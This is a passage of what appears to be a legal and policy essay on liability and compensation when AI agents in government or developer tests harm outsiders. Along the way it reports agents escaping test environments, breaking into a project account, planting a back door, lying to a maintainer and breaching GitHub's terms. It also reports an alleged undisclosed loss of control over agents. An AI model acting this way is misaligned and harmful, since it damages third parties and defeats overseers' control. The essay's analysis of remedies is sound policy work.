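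In an agent test, the exception would probably protect a decision to allow internet access to make the test realistic, but it would not protect a tester who connected an agent to the internet in breach of a mandatory rule. It is less certain whether the exception covers giving agents the wrong prompt. The government could argue that designing a test involves policy, but this mistake looks more like ordinary carelessness.

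This gives the American institute an incentive not to turn its guidance into binding rules of engagement, because the institute would be easier to sue if staff broke them. Congress could remove the incentive by making the government liable for harm to outsiders whether or not a rule existed.

The Act has two more exceptions relevant to harm like that in July. It excludes claims arising from misrepresentation and deceit, which might cover an agent's lies to a maintainer, and claims arising in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied the foreign-country exception to any injury suffered abroad, even if officials had made the relevant decisions in the United States. A maintainer harmed in Britain by an American institute's agent therefore could not sue under the Act.

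An American harmed by AISI would also have difficulty suing at home, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments from most lawsuits there. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. An appeals court dismissed his claim because the exception he relied on requires the whole wrong to take place in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly acted partly from abroad. An American could sue the Crown in England instead, though the court might have to apply the law of the place where the damage occurred.

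### How California argues that an attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the intrusion at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew that its models could attack networks and behave unpredictably. The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections for testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

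No court has ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it supports the argument on foreseeability, because the next tester will find it harder to claim surprise as more laboratories report the problem.

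Part of California's argument would also work against AISI, which knew that its agents could hack and ran them without filters or purpose-built monitoring. If AISI argued that it had not foreseen attacks on real people, a claimant would ask how it had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models. AISI is in a stronger position than OpenAI on past warnings, because nobody has shown that it ignored alerts from earlier tests.

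California's two legal theories are hard to apply to a government institute. The first, the state's Unfair Competition Law, covers business practices, but an institute sells nothing and has no profits to surrender. An appeals court also held in *Trinkle v. California State Lottery* (1999) that the law does not allow claims against public bodies. The second is public nuisance, an interference with rights shared by a community. A state generally cannot regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent, and AISI could claim immunity as part of a foreign government.

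Even if California wins, most of the remedies would not compensate the people affected. The state wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly. The penalties would go to public funds, and a volunteer who paid OpenAI nothing has no money to get back.

### Sharing the cost by contract

An institute, a developer and a contractor can agree in advance who will pay for any harm. Commercial penetration testers have long done this through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. The client typically promises to cover claims against the tester if the client authorised an attack on a system it did not own. The tester accepts liability for going outside the agreed scope, often up to a cap based on its fee or insurance. Contracts commonly remove the cap for deliberate wrongdoing.

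Testers also carry professional liability insurance for mistakes in their work, and often a separate cyber policy. Insurers usually exclude deliberate attacks, so the written scope also helps show whether a loss is covered. A policy written for human testers may not cover an agent's choice of target. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

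Liability insurance generally pays only when the insured is legally liable, so if the law gives a volunteer maintainer no claim, the insurer owes nothing. A maintainer also cannot normally enforce an indemnity between an institute and a developer. GitHub might have a contract claim over the agents' actions in July, since it confirmed that they had broken its terms. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that a claim for such a breach may be the most immediate legal route, but it would belong to GitHub rather than to the people using its site.

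A better contract would require the institute to pay outsiders first and recover the money afterwards from whoever caused the problem. The final cost could then depend on the cause:

| Cause of the harm | Who should bear the final cost |
|---|---|
| The institute approved an open connection or wrote the wrong prompt | Institute |
| A contractor connected an environment that the contract said must be sealed | Contractor, up to its insured limit |
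| The developer knew of similar behaviour and did not tell the institute | Developer |
| Nobody can establish the cause | Institute, because it chose to run the test |

The contract should also name the person who checks that the network is sealed. Lowenstein Sandler notes that in the tests Irregular ran for Anthropic, a misunderstanding between the two companies made a configuration error worse. Without such a contract, a British court could still divide the cost among those legally responsible for the same damage, and the 1947 Act allows the Crown to take part.

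Governments have less freedom than companies to promise indemnities. The Antideficiency Act generally prevents an American agency from accepting an open-ended liability that Congress has not funded. British departments usually carry their own risks instead of buying insurance, and need Treasury approval for unusual indemnities. An indemnity with a fixed cap would be easier to approve in both countries.

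### Forty hours of unpaid work

Suppose a volunteer in Leeds maintains a small networking program. An agent that AISI is testing finds a leaked password, gets into the project's account and hides a back door in the code. AISI warns her the next day. She deletes the back door in ten minutes, then spends 40 hours reading every recent change, replacing keys, rebuilding the program and answering worried users. At £50 an hour, her time is worth £2,000, but she has lost no wages and her computer still works.

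| Route | What helps her | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal compensation order | A court can order an offender to pay a victim | No tester knew of the intrusion, and it is unclear whether the Act binds the Crown |
| Negligence | AISI controlled the agent and has admitted mistakes | She lost time, and no property of hers was clearly damaged |
| Data protection | AISI may have to prove it was not responsible | The hours went on the code, not on misuse of her personal data |
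| GitHub's terms | The agent broke them | The claim is GitHub's |
| Parliamentary ombudsman | The service is free and can recommend compensation | An MP has to refer the complaint, and the government can reject the recommendation |
| Voluntary payment by AISI | Treasury rules let departments pay without being legally liable | AISI can refuse |

Negligence is her best legal claim, but £2,000 is too little to justify suing. A claim that small would normally go through the small claims procedure, where the winner usually cannot recover a lawyer's fees. She would have to argue an undecided point of law against government lawyers, probably without a lawyer of her own. The voluntary payment is her only realistic route to compensation, and AISI could offer it without waiting for a new law.

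If she lived in Ohio and the American institute had run the test, she could file a claim with its parent department under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The department could settle a claim of this size itself or refuse it on the grounds that approving the test was discretionary or that state law did not compensate lost time. Under the CFAA, her 40 hours alone would reach the $5,000 threshold only if a court valued them at $125 an hour or more. She would still have to overcome the government's immunity and the lack of intent.

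The Commons business committee's proposed digital rights framework could close some of these gaps if it covered the Crown and recognised lost time.

### A no-fault fund or a claim for negligence

Legislators could instead create a fund that pays anyone harmed by an agent in a government test, whether or not the testers were careless. Governments already do this for some activities that benefit the public but occasionally injure someone. The United States, for example, has a fund for certain vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose.

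The best argument for a fund is that outsiders bear a risk they never accepted, while the institute holds nearly all the evidence about what went wrong. For a loss of £2,000, proving negligence would cost more than the claim is worth. Claimants on a fund would need to show only that the agent reached them and that the loss followed, and the institute's logs could usually help them do so. AISI could also be more open about its mistakes, since it could admit to a wrong prompt without giving a claimant the main part of a case.

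Small claims would be cheap to pay. If 25 people each lost 40 hours at £50 an hour, the total would be £50,000, or about 0.014% of the £360 million the government has committed to AISI. Some people might exaggerate their hours, but the fund could set a standard rate and ask for receipts or a work record for claims above a certain number of hours.

Fault-based claims have a different advantage: a court examines why the harm happened, whereas a fund can pay for the same mistake every year without anyone doing so. In a negligence case, a judge can require approval records from the institute, decide whether its precautions were reasonable, and publish a judgment that other testers can follow. This matters because no regulator currently does this work for institutes. The financial deterrent is weaker than for a company, since taxpayers fund the damages, but a public finding of negligence would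 still embarrass the institute and its minister.

That advantage would do little for the Leeds maintainer, because her case would never reach a judge. A fund should therefore compensate people for small losses, perhaps up to £10,000, within a month. The money should come out of the institute's testing budget, so that repeated incidents leave it with less to spend on tests. Someone who accepts a payment should still be able to sue for a larger loss, though a court would deduct what the fund had already paid.

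A small fund could not pay for the harm from a successful supply-chain attack on thousands of companies. Britain's nuclear law offers a model for harm on that scale. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a site's operator is liable for certain damage without proof of fault and must have insurance or other financial cover up to a limit. Public funds may help with claims above that limit. Parliament could make an institute liable in the same way when its agent damages an outsider's systems or data. The law would have to cover lost time and money expressly, or many victims would face the same obstacle as the maintainer.
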